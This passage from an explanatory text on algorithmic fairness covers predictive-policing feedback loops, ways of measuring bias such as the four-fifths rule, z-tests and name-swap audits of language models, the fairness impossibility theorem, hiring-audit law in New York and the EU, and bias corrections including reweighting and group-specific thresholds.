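Two hypothetical districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Because the police used to patrol North more, they have 60 crimes on record there and 40 in South. Each year they send out 100 patrols, and each patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. The table compares two ways of using the records.

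| | North's share of records if patrols follow the records in proportion | North's share if all patrols go to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 year | 60% | 80% |
| After 2 years | 60% | 87% |
| After 3 years | 60% | 90% |

When patrols are proportional to records, the original error persists indefinitely, and each year's data appear to confirm it. When all patrols go to the apparent hot spot, the error grows. In both cases the forecasts would look accurate, because the police find crime where the software sends them. Dividing the crimes found by the number of patrols would show that the districts are equal, as long as some patrols still visit South.

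#### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) turned this process into a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. It uses an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a blue ball for each one in B:

1. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the district of that colour.
2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, *λ*A or *λ*B.
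3. If it finds one, the police add a ball of the same colour.

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. If the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In 40% of such cities, one district would end up with more than 80% of the patrols only because of a few early finds. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 blue balls, A's share usually settles within about five percentage points of 60%. When the police start with more records, the long-run split of patrols tends to stay closer to the split in those records.

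If the true crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets almost all of the patrols, though this can take a very long time. If A has 10% more crime and each district starts with 50 records, A's fair share of patrols is 52%. Its actual share would typically reach 65% only after about 70,000 recorded crimes. Real software that concentrates patrols on a few top-ranked places could shift them much faster, as in the table.

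Ensign and colleagues' correction changes only what enters the records. After a patrol finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second ball has the *other* colour. If *p* is A's current share of the balls, then on any day

P(add a red ball) = *p* × *λ*A × (1 − *p*)

P(add a blue ball) = (1 − *p*) × *λ*B × *p*

Both probabilities include the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the police add red and blue balls in the ratio *λ*A to *λ*B, however unequal the patrols are. If *p* = 0.6 and the crime rates are equal, each probability is 0.24 times the crime rate, and A's share drifts back towards 50%.

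The correction discards 52% of the finds in this example, and would discard more if patrols were more uneven. The police could instead keep every find and divide it by the probability that they would patrol the district where it was made, which is the same idea as reweighting approved borrowers. Neither method works if a district gets no patrols. In the researchers' model, crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it without a correction.

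Benefit screening can produce the same loop if an office counts uninvestigated applications as error-free each time it trains a new model.

#### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published predictive policing algorithm from PredPol, then a leading vendor, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with census-based data on the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but recorded drug crimes clustered in largely non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent the police back to those areas and targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

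The researchers then simulated a feedback loop by assuming that the police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further above its forecasts for other places. This increase follows from the 20% assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records, not how many extra records real patrols would produce. Drug use is also an imperfect benchmark for police records, because the records include dealing, which may be concentrated in fewer places than use.

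#### Evidence from real patrols

PredPol's defenders reply that the company did not forecast drug crimes. It relied mainly on burglaries, car thefts and similar offences that victims report, so extra patrols would not generate records in the same way. This answers the Oakland study well, but victims do not report crime equally everywhere. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated a hot-spot model with survey data from Bogotá. The model underestimated crime where fewer victims went to the police, and so sent too many patrols to some districts and too few to others.

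Patrols may also deter crime, which the urn model leaves out. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. If the data come from victims' reports, successful patrols would lower a district's recorded crime and the loop would partly correct itself, but if the data come from what officers find, the loop can still grow.

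The most direct test of racial bias comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when officers were randomly assigned the algorithm's maps with arrests on days when they were assigned maps made by human analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes this better evidence than most. The result shows that the algorithm did not add noticeably to whatever bias the analysts had, but not that either kind of map was fair, since both drew on the same records. A trial that alternates between the maps is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over years.

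Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo later obtained 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of American police forces. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that the software tended to target neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and spare whiter ones. The forecasts alone cannot show whether the targeted neighbourhoods had more crime, or whether earlier forecasts had raised their recorded crime figures.

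A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a police captain said the force had hardly used them, and The Markup found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a crime that the police later recorded. Measuring a feedback loop in practice would take several years of records showing where the software recommended patrols, where officers went, and which crimes they discovered themselves rather than learned about from victims.

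## Measuring bias in data, models and decisions

Many kinds of bias are quicker to measure than a feedback loop. Developers can start with the training data, before they have a model to test.

### Checks on the training data

Suppose a benefits office plans to train a model on past applications and first compares the two groups it serves.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current applicants | 70% | 30% |
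| Share of training records | 82% | 18% |
| Records with no income | 4% | 12% |
| Records labelled as containing a mistake | 10% | 16% |

Group B has only 0.6 times as many records as its share of applicants would suggest. The office should compare the records with the people it will use the model on. If B were also 18% of the national population, comparing the records with the census would not reveal the shortfall. Dropping the records with no income would reduce B's share of the records further, to 16.8%.

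The label rates are harder to interpret, because group B's rate would also be higher if investigators had searched its applications more thoroughly or judged them more harshly. To find out whether they did, the office could have new staff check a random sample of applications from each group without knowing which group each application came from.

A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to check for. The office mixes the training records with recent applications, trains a model to predict which set each record came from, and tests it on records it hasn't seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that this model distinguishes the sets no better than chance, while an AUC near 1 means that the sets differ in some way. For example, a network identified almost perfectly which of two hospitals an X-ray came from. The difference may be harmless, such as a new date format, so the office still has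 to find out which columns the model used to distinguish the sets.

The same method shows whether the other inputs reveal a person's group. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether language models could infer a candidate's cultural background from résumés without identifying details. Nearly all could when the remaining cues were strong, but their results varied when the cues were faint. A high score in such a test suggests that deleting the group column will not be enough, but it does not prove that the decision model uses the information.

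### Checks on the model

Analysts test a trained model on cases held back from training and compare its results across groups. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) describe three criteria for such comparisons in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*.

| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups | Whom it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Selection rate | Everyone |
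| Separation | False positive rate and false negative rate | People with the same true outcome |
| Sufficiency | Precision, or the true risk at each score | People who received the same prediction |

Reducing a criterion to one number can hide a problem. Benítez-Peña and colleagues' formula for separation averages two gaps between groups, one in the false positive rate and one in the share of true cases found. If the first gap is +10 percentage points and the second is −10, the average is zero, although the model treats the groups differently in both respects. Reporting each gap separately is safer.

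Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions. The difference between the predictions for two people may be at most *L* × *d*, where *d* measures how different the people are and *L* is a constant. Someone has to decide what goes into *d*. If it includes the applicant's district, two equally able applicants from different districts count as different, and the model can treat them differently and still pass the test.

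*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 code repositories that used software libraries for detecting or reducing bias. Developers measured gaps between whole groups more often than gaps between subgroups or individuals. In discussions of the libraries, users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting.

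### Real applicants and the four-fifths rule

Testing the model alone leaves out the people who act on its scores, so analysts also compare what happened to real applicants. In American hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) follow guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and also require the gap to be statistically significant.

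They test significance with a two-proportion z-test. Let *s*A and *s*B be the selection rates, *n*A and *n*B the numbers of applicants, and *q* the selection rate of both groups together. Then

*z* = (*s*A − *s*B) / √[*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

If the groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The two tests can give conflicting results, as these invented employers show.

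| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 25 of 50 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Larger employer, same rates | 250 of 500 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 | 3.60 |
| Very large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.08 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule but passes the z-test. One more selection from B would bring its ratio to exactly 0.80, so the result could easily be chance. With the same rates and ten times as many applicants, chance is no longer a good explanation. The very large employer passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio well above 0.8, but fails the z-test. The gap in its selection rates is almost certainly real and affects about 500 people.

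Pymetrics used games to screen applicants for 156 employers. Its algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. With more than 100,000 Black applicants in the data, chance can't explain the difference. Pooled figures like these can hide larger gaps in individual jobs.

The four-fifths rule is also insensitive when an employer selects nearly everyone. If 99% of group A and 90% of group B pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.91, yet group B's applicants are ten times as likely to fail as group A's.

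Small gaps can compound over several stages. If group B's selection rate is 0.9 times group A's at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that used a vendor's platform to search for and shortlist candidates. The agency lacked key information about how the platform matched people to jobs, so it could not have done a full audit on its own.

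Outcomes for real applicants are not enough to identify the cause of a disparity. A ratio of 0.7 may arise because the system is biased, because the groups' qualifications differ, or because an employer advertised in places where few strong candidates from group B would see the job.

### Changing only the name

A paired test removes differences in qualifications by submitting two applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. Economists first used this method on employers. In one experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The companies called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

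Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They asked each model whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs that differed only in the name. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer reveal nothing about a preference, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the others. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The test statistic is

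(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap was therefore 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The statistic is about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2023 model in the comparison.

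Testing many models also produces false alarms. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have about a 50% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if no model is biased. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this, two of the later models' gaps were no longer significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. To check that their method could find a bias, they added artificial gaps to the rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The result is therefore good evidence that names don't have large effects in these models, but weaker evidence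 against small effects.

The design of a paired test can affect its results as much as the names do. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, or only in a hobby, it ranked them equal every time. But when asked what such a request was for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias, so the ties are weak evidence of how they would rank real candidates. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by varying the quality of the applications. In those tests, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference between groups, or more.

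Forcing a choice between equal candidates can create apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, most models chose whichever candidate came first. When the researchers forced the models to choose between candidates with and without an Anglo background, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe adverse impact. The difference disappeared when the researchers allowed ties.

Even a well-designed paired test can miss bias that works through inputs other than the one the test changes. The health-care cost algorithm would have passed, because changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

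### Why the measures conflict

A system can do well on one measure and badly on another for purely arithmetical reasons. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value (precision).

1. As a share of the group, true positives are *p* × (1 − FNR).
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive.
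3. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that the precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups, which have 1,000 people each.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
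| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

The false positive rate is four times as high in the first group, even though the system finds the same share of true cases in both groups and its flags are equally likely to be correct.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, and the recorded base rates in the data from Broward County, Florida, were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.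 With those base rates, if precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Statistics could not settle this argument, because the choice of measure depends on what a wrong rating does to people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high-risk. If the policy adds six months, and the false positive rates are 0.30 in the first group and 0.075 in the second, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.35 months more than their counterparts in the second. If a high-risk rating instead brings voluntary help, a false positive does much less harm.

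#### What the theorem rules out

If two groups have different base rates, a system that finds at least some true cases but also makes some false positives can't have exactly the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. Any two of the three can be equal across the groups.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives equal base rates and a perfect classifier as the only exceptions, which is slightly too strict. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in every group. If it also missed 40% of the true cases in each group, it would be imperfect, but its precision, false positive rate and miss rate would all be equal across groups.

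*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts that when base rates differ between groups, no two of three fairness criteria (equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration) can both hold. There are trivial exceptions, such as a lottery, which gives every group the same selection and error rates but has no predictive value.

A system can often improve on one measure without getting worse on another, because most systems are not at the limit of what is possible. People often misread the theorem as ruling this out. In the following invented example, a developer collects better data on group B and retrains the model, without changing the results for group A.

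| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% | 78% |

All three gaps shrink, from between 12 and 20 percentage points to about three. The theorem says only that they can't all reach zero.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied which combinations of rates are possible when such small gaps between groups are allowed. If each measure may differ by up to five points, many combinations are possible when the base rates are less than 20 points apart. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that kept the gaps small enough. Among Taiwanese borrowers, 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, and such a selection existed whatever share of people they selected. Among patients in Bangladesh,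 90.1% of women and 44.8% of men had diabetes, and such a selection existed only when they selected 5% to 10% of patients.

The researchers chose these selections using the recorded outcomes, which would not be available to a real model in advance. Their results show that nearly equal rates are mathematically possible, but not that a developer can train a model to achieve them. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) provide more practical evidence. They improved several conflicting measures at once by adjusting a model's outputs, with little loss of performance.

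### Missing groups, small groups and bad labels

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess it, so they expect that they undercounted the jobs with adverse impact. Demographic data may become scarcer in the United States. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year.

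When data doesn't record a person's group, analysts can estimate it from the person's surname and address. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 0.1% of all members of A and 0.3% of all members of B live in the person's neighbourhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives relative weights of 0.06 for A and 0.12 for B, so the probability that the person belongs to B is 0.12 / 0.18, or 67%. The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

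Errors in estimating people's group membership can hide a real gap. If an employer selects 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.75. Suppose the groups are the same size and the estimate is right for 80% of each, with errors unrelated to selection. The selection rate is then 47.5% for people labelled A and 40% for those labelled B. The measured ratio is 0.84, so the employer appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

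The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model penalises applicants from one neighbourhood, and the estimate counts most people there as members of B. Penalised members of A who are wrongly counted as B will then lower B's measured selection rate instead of A's.

Analysts also need to look at combinations of groups. An employer might select 60 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 white men. Comparing only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, would show a selection rate of 50% for each group. But each further division leaves fewer people in each group. With 30 applicants in each of two groups and 15 selected from the first, the gap is significant under the z-test only if the employer selects seven or fewer from the second, an impact ratio of 0.47 or less.

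Combining attributes such as race and gender also makes the conflict between measures harder to avoid. The base rate for all women, for example, lies between the rates for Black women and white women, so the highest and lowest rates are usually further apart among the smaller groups. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing groups this way can't shrink the largest difference in base rates.

An audit can make a biased tool look fair if the labels used for testing are themselves biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring in which the classifiers looked fair on the usual measures. When the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data, a gap of ten percentage points remained, and in some conditions the direction of the measured discrimination reversed. The paper also warns that a tool may appear unbiased only because it performs poorly,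 so an audit should check whether the tool can identify suitable candidates at all.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers certain automated tools that private employers or city agencies use for hiring or promotion. The law's main requirements, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, are that an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year and that the employer publish the results and tell applicants it uses such a tool.

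The audits cover only race and sex, and they measure selection rates, not whether the tool predicts good performance. The law applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can say it is not covered if it gives human managers that role.

Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers, so the missing documents don't show that the other employers broke it. Most of the published audits reported ratios that met the four-fifths rule, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits. An unfavourable audit could help applicants sue, so a lawyer may see publishing it as riskier than ignoring the law.

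Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the responsible agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive in general, according to its November alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

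Federal policy is moving the other way. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Civil Rights Act and New York's requirement to publish impact ratios would remain in force, and applicants could still sue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

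Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which partly addresses the lack of data on group membership.

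The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups affected. But Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act only encourages these organisations to involve those groups "where appropriate".

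## Correcting bias before, during and after training

When an audit finds a gap between groups, developers can change the training data or adjust the existing model. Changing the data is usually slower, but it can add information that adjusting the model cannot.

### Repairing the data first

If the training data contains few records from a group, developers can collect more. Giving the existing records more weight is easier but adds no information, so counting each of 50 patients four times is not as good as finding 150 more. Weighting cannot help if the data contains no records from a group, as with the 16- and 17-year-olds in the child-welfare model.

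If the label is a poor proxy, developers can replace it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-care cost algorithm. The technical methods below would not have led to this change, because they use whatever label the developers chose.

Developers can also document where the records came from, who labelled them, which rows they dropped and how they filled in missing values. This helps people work out which correction a model needs, although it doesn't change any predictions itself. For example, if a note explained how officials chose which benefit applications to investigate, the next developer would know not to treat the uninvestigated ones as error-free.

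When such repairs are impossible or take too long, developers use technical corrections, which researchers group by when they take place. The table draws on *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues.

| When | What changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data | Works with any type of model | The cost in accuracy is hard to predict |
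| During training | What the model optimises | Usually the best balance of accuracy and equality | Ties the correction to one type of model and can take a lot of computing |
| After training | Scores or decisions | No retraining | May need to know each person's group at the time of the decision |

In the 204 code repositories that Das and colleagues examined, developers most often corrected bias during training. Users of the software libraries generally lacked the expertise to check whether a correction had worked.

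### Before training: reweighting

Reweighting makes some training examples count more and others less, so that group and label are no longer related in the data. Amsterdam used it on Smart Check. For a person in group *g* with label *y*, the weight is

*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. Suppose managers rated 1,000 past job applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. They rated 480 applicants "suitable", the positive label, so P(positive) is 0.48.

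| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 360 | 0.6 × 0.48 = 28.8% | 36% | 0.8 | 288 |
| A, negative | 240 | 0.6 × 0.52 = 31.2% | 24% | 1.3 | 312 |
| B, positive | 120 | 0.4 × 0.48 = 19.2% | 12% | 1.6 | 192 |
| B, negative | 280 | 0.4 × 0.52 = 20.8% | 28% | 0.74 | 208 |

Before reweighting, 60% of A and 30% of B had a positive label. Afterwards the weighted rate is 48% in both groups.

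This weighting equalises the training labels, but not the model's errors in use. Suppose the model's only input is a test. In group A, 80% of suitable people pass it, but in group B only 60% do, and 20% of unsuitable people pass in each group. A model trained on the original data and one trained on the weighted data will both select everyone who passes, because in both datasets most people who pass are suitable. Both models miss 20% of the suitable people in A and 40% of those in B, and both select 56% of A and 32% of B.

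Reweighting also treats every difference in the labels between the groups as a mistake. The weights may undo some of the damage if the managers underrated B, but if the label records a disease that really is rarer in B, the model will learn a false rate.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* applied four methods to standard datasets. In American census data, where a positive label means an income above $50,000, the disadvantaged group had positive labels at 0.36 times the other group's rate. Reweighting raised this ratio to exactly 1, as its formula guarantees. A second method, which re-encodes the records to hide group membership, labelled all 1,000 applicants in a German dataset as good credit risks, which removes the gap between groups but leaves a lender nothing to learn from the labels.

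A third method appeared to have almost no effect, but the comparison is weak evidence against it because the method edits only the inputs and the comparison measured mostly labels. The researchers also trained a simple model on the reweighted census data. The gaps between groups were generally smaller than before reweighting across a range of thresholds, with similar accuracy.

### Before training: removing only the unfair influence

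Reweighting removes the whole relation between group and label, while causal pre-processing tries to remove only the part that someone has judged unfair. Causal pre-processing relies on a causal diagram, whose arrows show which facts influence which others.

*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) uses the example of hiring for manual labour, where sex influences hiring both directly and through physical strength. If strength is a legitimate reason to hire someone, it is an "admissible" attribute. The method changes the data so that sex can affect hiring only through strength. Formally, changing a person's sex must not change their chance of being hired when the admissible attributes are held fixed, whether or not any other attributes are also held fixed.

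Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, with these results.

| | Applicants | Hired in the original data | Hired if only strength counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 300 | 80% | 72.5% |
| Strong women | 100 | 50% | 72.5% |
| Other men | 200 | 40% | 20% |
| Other women | 400 | 10% | 20% |
| All men | 500 | 64% | 51.5% |
| All women | 500 | 18% | 30.5% |

The correction reduces the gap from 46 percentage points to 21, and the remaining gap comes from differences in strength. Reweighting would set both rates to 41%. Which result is right depends on whether the job really requires strength, which can't be determined by statistics.

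The method therefore needs people to agree on a causal model. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025), a domain expert has to specify the diagram and then judge whether each pathway is fair. Zheng and colleagues point out that the diagram is often unknown, so they designed CausalPre to infer the relevant relationships from the data. But the user still has to decide which attributes are admissible.

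Experts sometimes disagree about whether an attribute is fair to use. A postcode can reveal a loan applicant's race, but it can also indicate that the town's only factory is about to close. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) keeps the useful information by estimating a hidden factor, such as the local economy, and blocking the postcode's other influence. In tests with disputed attributes, this cut discrimination by 80% on one census dataset, 46% on the COMPAS data and 77% on another census dataset, while predictive performance fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2% respectively.

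These figures depend on the same judgements about which attributes are admissible as the method does, because the measure of discrimination compares people who share those attributes. The method also assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to race. This assumption is doubtful for local economies, since a factory closure may hit a town that is mostly Black or mostly white.

Causal pre-processing can reduce the conflict between fairness measures in the adjusted data. In a simulation in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), selection rates and false positive rates differed between groups by up to 22% in the original data. After pre-processing, models trained without any constraint came close to meeting all the measures at once. This doesn't contradict the theorem described earlier, because the adjusted data represent a world in which the groups' outcomes are much more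 alike than in the real world, where their recorded base rates still differ.

### During training: changing the objective

A developer can also tell the training software to keep a gap small. Let *e*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f*, and *s*A(*f*) and *s*B(*f*) its selection rates in the two groups. Training under a fairness constraint means to

minimise *e*(*f*) subject to |*s*A(*f*) − *s*B(*f*)| ≤ *ε*

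where *ε* is the largest gap the developer will accept. The developer can constrain false negative rates or another measure instead. A softer version minimises *e*(*f*) + *λ* × gap, where a larger *λ* makes the gap count for more.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes a classic way to solve the constrained problem by turning it into a series of ordinary training runs that weight some errors more heavily than others. The result is a randomised model, so two identical applicants can get different answers by chance.

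Training for the worst-off group instead minimises max(*e*A, *e*B), the larger of the two groups' error rates. This works badly when one group is harder to predict for reasons that no model can overcome, such as poor photographs. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data, the lowest error rate any model could reach is 5% in group A and 30% in group B, and the developer can choose among three models.

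| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Furthest above a group's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 36% | 9.0% | 6 points |
| Q | 9% | 33% | 11.4% | 4 points |
| R | 25% | 31% | 25.6% | 20 points |

Ordinary training picks P. Training for the worst-off group picks R, which lowers B's error rate by two points compared with Q but raises A's by 16. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares training for the worst-off group with minimax regret, which measures each group against its own best possible result and would pick Q. The paper proposes measuring how far each group has moved from a starting point towards its best result, and making the smallest of these relative improvements as large as possible. This also picks Q if the starting point is guessing that is wrong half the time. Both alternatives require an estimate of each group's best possible result, which is hard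 to get for a group with few records.

### After training: a threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to correct a finished model by adjusting its decisions. Its criterion of "equal opportunity" requires that people who deserve the good outcome, such as loan applicants who would repay, have the same chance of getting it in every group.

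Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and the score is the true chance that they will repay.

| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 600 | 180 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, the lender approves 450 of the 720 people in group A who would repay (62.5%), but only 180 of the 480 in group B (37.5%). Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 raises the number approved to 300 of the 480, also 62.5%.

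Equalised odds, a stricter criterion, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in both groups. Here those chances would be 17.9% in A and 19.2% in B. A lender may have to approve some applicants by lottery to make approval rates exactly equal across the groups, both for people who would repay and for people who would default.

The lower threshold costs the lender money. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $2,000, the 200 extra loans reduce profit from $490,000 to $450,000. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender now loses money when its score fails to identify reliable borrowers in B, and so has a reason to improve the score. *Equality of opportunity in supervised learning* (2018), a summary with the same title as their paper, reports that equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit in their case study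 of American credit scores.

The main legal objection is that the lender would treat people differently because of their group. An applicant with a score of 0.6 would get a loan in group B but be refused in group A. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Benítez-Peña and colleagues raise the ethical objection that equality between groups can require treating similar individuals unequally.

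Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that a single threshold also treats similar people differently, since it refuses reliable borrowers in B more often than reliable borrowers in A. But when the lender decides, it can see applicants' scores and can't tell which of them are reliable. The case for separate thresholds is stronger when the same score means different things in different groups, for example because the label understates one group's illness.

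Reweighting and constrained training can use group membership only during training. Two applicants with the same inputs then get the same score, which may be easier to defend in court.

### What the benchmarks found

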